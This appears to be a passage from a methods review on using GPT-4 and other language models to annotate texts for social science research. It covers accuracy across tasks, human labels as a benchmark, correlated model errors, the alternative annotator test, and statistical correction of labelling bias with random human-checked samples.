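A study of one task cannot show how much GPT-4's accuracy varies between tasks. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, repeated 27 annotation tasks from 11 published social science studies, the same tasks on which their team tested the consistency score. They turned every task into yes/no questions, refined each prompt on 250 texts and then tested it on up to 1,000 others:

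| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Accuracy looks much better than F1 because many of the categories were rare. In the median task, only 24.5% of the texts belonged to the category.

GPT-4's precision, recall or both were below 0.5 in nine of the 27 tasks. Results also varied within a single data set of speeches in the US Congress, where F1 was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another. A good score on one category is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 will score well on another, even with the same texts.

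GPT-4 did best on tasks that resembled summarising and worse on those that required cultural knowledge or inferences about a conversation. It also did poorly where the original human coders had agreed least. Among tasks with medium or high agreement, though, the level of agreement hardly predicted how well GPT-4 did.

Recall was higher than precision in 20 of the tasks, so GPT-4 more often marked too much than too little. Pangakis and Wolken suggest using it to collect candidates for human coders to check. This helps when a category is rare, because the coders can skip most of the texts, but they will not see the cases GPT-4 missed.

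They also trained BERT classifiers on human labels. GPT-4 did better in 18 of 27 tasks when BERT had 250 training examples, but BERT did better in 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data to train it on 1,000. A project that already has 1,000 human labels may therefore not need GPT-4 for annotation quality.

Pangakis and Wolken used data from password-protected archives or from the original researchers to avoid contamination. Contamination occurs when a model repeats labels it saw in training, and so scores better than it would on a new corpus. GPT-4 may have seen some of the tweets or speeches in the 27 tasks, but it almost certainly had not seen the labels.

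They think this may explain why GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies. That is plausible, but the tasks were also different and may have been harder. Even comparing old and new texts on the same task can be misleading. Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's accuracy in judging relevance was 70% on tweets from 2020–2021 but only 59% on tweets from January 2023. They attribute the drop to a change of subject, though it looks like the effect of memorisation. Many of the newer tweets were about suspended users, and the instructions had no example of that.

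### Whether human labels are a fair standard

All these accuracy figures except Törnberg's count a difference from the human label as the model's mistake. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked new readers to choose between the human and model labels. They had GPT-4 Turbo label 1,500 texts from three data sets with emotion labels, then dropped the texts it refused to label and those where its labels were identical to the human ones. For the remaining 990 texts, 59 evaluators saw both sets of labels without knowing their source.

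GPT-4's labels received 62% of the votes, and 53 of the 59 evaluators chose them more often than the human labels. The preference was strongest in the data set with 28 categories, at 66%. Niu and colleagues suggest that such a long list overloads human annotators. They conclude that scoring a model against human labels tends to underestimate it.

The votes do not establish that GPT-4 was right, because evaluators often disagreed with each other. When three of them felt confident about a text, all three preferred the same source only 40.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen at random between the two sources.

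In one of the data sets, people described an occasion when they had felt a particular emotion, such as anger or guilt, so the label records what the writer reported feeling. GPT-4 still received 61% of the votes on texts where its label differed from the writer's. Readers evidently found GPT-4's label more plausible from the text, but it was wrong by the writer's own account. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the writer felt or what a reader would infer.

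Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that many disagreements between LLMs and human annotators are not errors by either side. They took one yes/no category, such as whether a text makes a moral appeal, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 models labelled the texts independently from identical codebooks. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and did not include GPT-4.

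The models agreed with the human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the average alpha between annotators was 0.61, and all models except Mistral 7B had alphas of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the alpha between annotators was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

Disagreements, whether among people or models, also tended to fall on the same texts. In the higher-agreement studies, a model matched one person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed and 66% when they did not. For two of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited specialists with doctorates. These specialists agreed with one another on 93% of the texts the models agreed on most and 60% of those the models agreed on least. With two labels, 60% is not far above the 50% expected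 from coin flips.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute this pattern to ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules. Their best evidence is an experiment with the codebook for a category about an adversary's domestic politics. When they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between several recent models and those people reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

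However, the human standard in this study was low. The three coders had no training, did no pilot coding and did not discuss difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. A model that matches an untrained coder may still be worse than a trained one. Nakamura and colleagues also wrote the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, which might have made the wording easier for models to apply, although the main findings held for three studies with original codebooks.

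Disagreement on the same texts may also arise because those texts are difficult, even if each has one correct label. People and models would both make more mistakes on a text that uses irony, for instance, or refers to a little-known event. The clearer codebook shows that ambiguous rules caused much of the disagreement in one study, but the causes may differ in the other 13.

### When models share their errors

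Agreement between models can be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the models may make the same mistakes. Suppose that five models each label 85% of the texts correctly in a yes/no task. If their mistakes were independent, all five would mislabel the same text less than once in 10,000 texts. If they all made the same mistakes, they would unanimously mislabel 15% of the texts.

Real models are somewhere in between. They learn from overlapping text and receive the same prompt, so they may misread the same slang or apply the same everyday meaning of a word instead of the codebook's. Pangakis and Wolken warn that errors in automated annotation are likely to be correlated and can systematically bias the labels. Human coders can also share errors, especially if the same person trained them.

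Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which several models disagree. This is a good way to find gaps in a codebook, but it misses the texts on which all the models are wrong in the same way, so the team also needs to check a random sample.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure for deciding whether a model is good enough to replace a human annotator. It tests whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. The procedure requires at least three people who have labelled the same sample of items, but no reference labels.

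For a classification task, the test works as follows:

1. Set one person aside, for example Anna.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as Anna.
3. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as Anna's, and give Anna a point if hers is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
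4. Calculate the share of items on which each side got a point, $\rho_{\text{model}}$ and $\rho_{\text{Anna}}$.
5. Test statistically whether $\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{Anna}} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper and faster the model is than the person.
6. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

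Suppose the model and Anna tie on 80 of 100 items, the model is closer to the other annotators on 8, and Anna is closer on 12. Then $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is 0.88 and $\rho_{\text{Anna}}$ is 0.92. Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts, whose time costs more. The model wins against Anna with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 (p < 0.001) but not with 0.1, because a gap of 0.04 in 100 items is still compatible with a true gap of 0.1 (p = 0.09). With the same proportions in 300 items, it would also win with 0.1 (p = 0.01).

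The choice of $\varepsilon$ can therefore decide the outcome, so researchers should set it before they see the results. The standard is more lenient when the human annotators are experts because replacing an expert saves more, but a project that needs expert quality may not want to make that trade.

The test is easier to pass when the task is hard for people. That is fair if the texts themselves are difficult, but it is a problem if the people were careless or the codebook was poor. In one of the 14 political science studies, on emotive rhetoric, alpha among the three coders was −0.02. When people agree no more than chance predicts, a model that answered at random would represent the group as well as any of its members, and it would pass the test with enough items.

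### How labelling errors bias later analysis

Most researchers use labels to study something else, such as whether teenagers apologise less often than older speakers. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even accurate labels can bias such an analysis, which is easy to demonstrate with numbers.

Suppose a corpus has 5,000 utterances by teenagers and 5,000 by older speakers, and that 10% of each group's utterances contain an apology. GPT-4 never marks an apology that is not there. It finds 90% of the older speakers' apologies but only 70% of the teenagers', because it does not recognise some of their slang. It misses 200 apologies in total, so its accuracy is 98%.

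GPT-4 labels 9% of older speakers' utterances and 7% of teenagers' as containing apologies, although the two groups actually apologise equally often. A regression of the label on age group would estimate that teenagers apologise 2 percentage points less often, with a standard error of about 0.5, and this false difference would be highly significant (p < 0.001).

If $e$ is GPT-4's label minus the correct one, with 1 for an apology and 0 for none, the estimated difference between the groups tends toward

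$$\beta + (\bar{e}_{\text{teenagers}} - \bar{e}_{\text{older}})$$

where $\beta$ is the true difference. Here $\beta$ is 0 and the average errors are −0.03 and −0.01, which gives −0.02. A larger corpus would not help. The standard error would shrink while the bias stayed the same, so the false result would look even more certain.

Errors that affect both groups equally also cause bias, but the bias is more predictable. If the true rates of apology were 10% and 12% and GPT-4 found 80% of the apologies in each group, the measured rates would be 8% and 9.6%. The difference would shrink from 2 points to 1.6.

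*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such errors change a study's conclusion. Baumann and colleagues had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science studies, varied choices such as the prompt, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With the best models, the conclusion differed from the one supported by the human labels for about one hypothesis in three, and with small models for about half. Some of these differences may be due to errors in the human labels. Even so, the choice of model and prompt gives researchers many opportunities for the p-hacking that Camuffo and colleagues warn about.

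### Correcting the bias with a random sample

Researchers can remove this bias if people label a random sample of the texts. Egami and colleagues introduced a method for doing so in 2023 under the name design-based supervised learning. Let $\hat{Y}_i$ be GPT-4's label for text *i*, $Y_i$ the human label, $S_i$ equal to 1 if the text is in the human-labelled sample and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ the probability of being selected. The analysis then replaces GPT-4's label with

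$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi}\,(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

For a text outside the sample, $\tilde{Y}_i$ is GPT-4's label. For a text in the sample, the formula also adds the difference between the human label and GPT-4's, multiplied by $1/\pi$ so that the text also represents similar ones that nobody checked. On average $S_i/\pi$ equals 1, so GPT-4's label cancels out and the average value of $\tilde{Y}_i$ is the human label, however poor GPT-4's labels are.

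Suppose people label a random 10% of the corpus, 500 utterances from each group. They should find about 15 of the 150 apologies by teenagers that GPT-4 missed, and about 5 of the 50 by older speakers. Because the sample is a tenth of the corpus, each of these apologies is counted ten times. GPT-4 found 350 apologies by teenagers, so the corrected total is 350 + 150 = 500, or 10% of their utterances. For older speakers it is 450 + 50 = 500, also 10%.

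| Labels used | Average estimate of the difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels for all 10,000 utterances | −2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Human labels for 1,000 utterances | 0 | 1.9 points |
| GPT-4's labels, corrected with the 1,000 human labels | 0 | 1.0 points |

The corrected estimate is free of the bias and nearly twice as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. More accurate GPT-4 labels would reduce the standard error further, because fewer errors would need correcting.

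The greater uncertainty makes real differences easier to miss. If teenagers really did apologise 1.5 points less often, a study with a standard error of 1.0 would usually fail to detect it. Baumann and colleagues also found in their data that corrections reduced false discoveries but caused researchers to miss more real effects. Labelling a larger sample by hand reduces the uncertainty.

The texts to be checked also have to be selected at random, with known probabilities. A team that checks only the texts on which GPT-4's runs disagreed cannot use the formula, because the other texts had no chance of being selected. The team can select texts with disagreements at a higher rate, provided that every text has some chance of selection and the calculation uses each text's own probability.

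The method treats the human label as correct. Nakamura and colleagues dispute this for ambiguous texts and propose reporting a range instead. The lower end counts all ambiguous texts as "no", and the upper end counts them as "yes". If 300 of 1,000 speeches clearly contain a moral appeal and another 100 could be read either way, the range is 30% to 40%. To avoid reading all 1,000 speeches, the researcher uses disagreement between models as a first guess at which ones are ambiguous. People then judge a random sample, and the same formula corrects the guess.

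The range can be too wide to be useful. If 10% of the speeches by each of two parties were ambiguous, the estimated difference between the parties could be off by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. In that case, a clearer codebook would improve the study more than a better model would.
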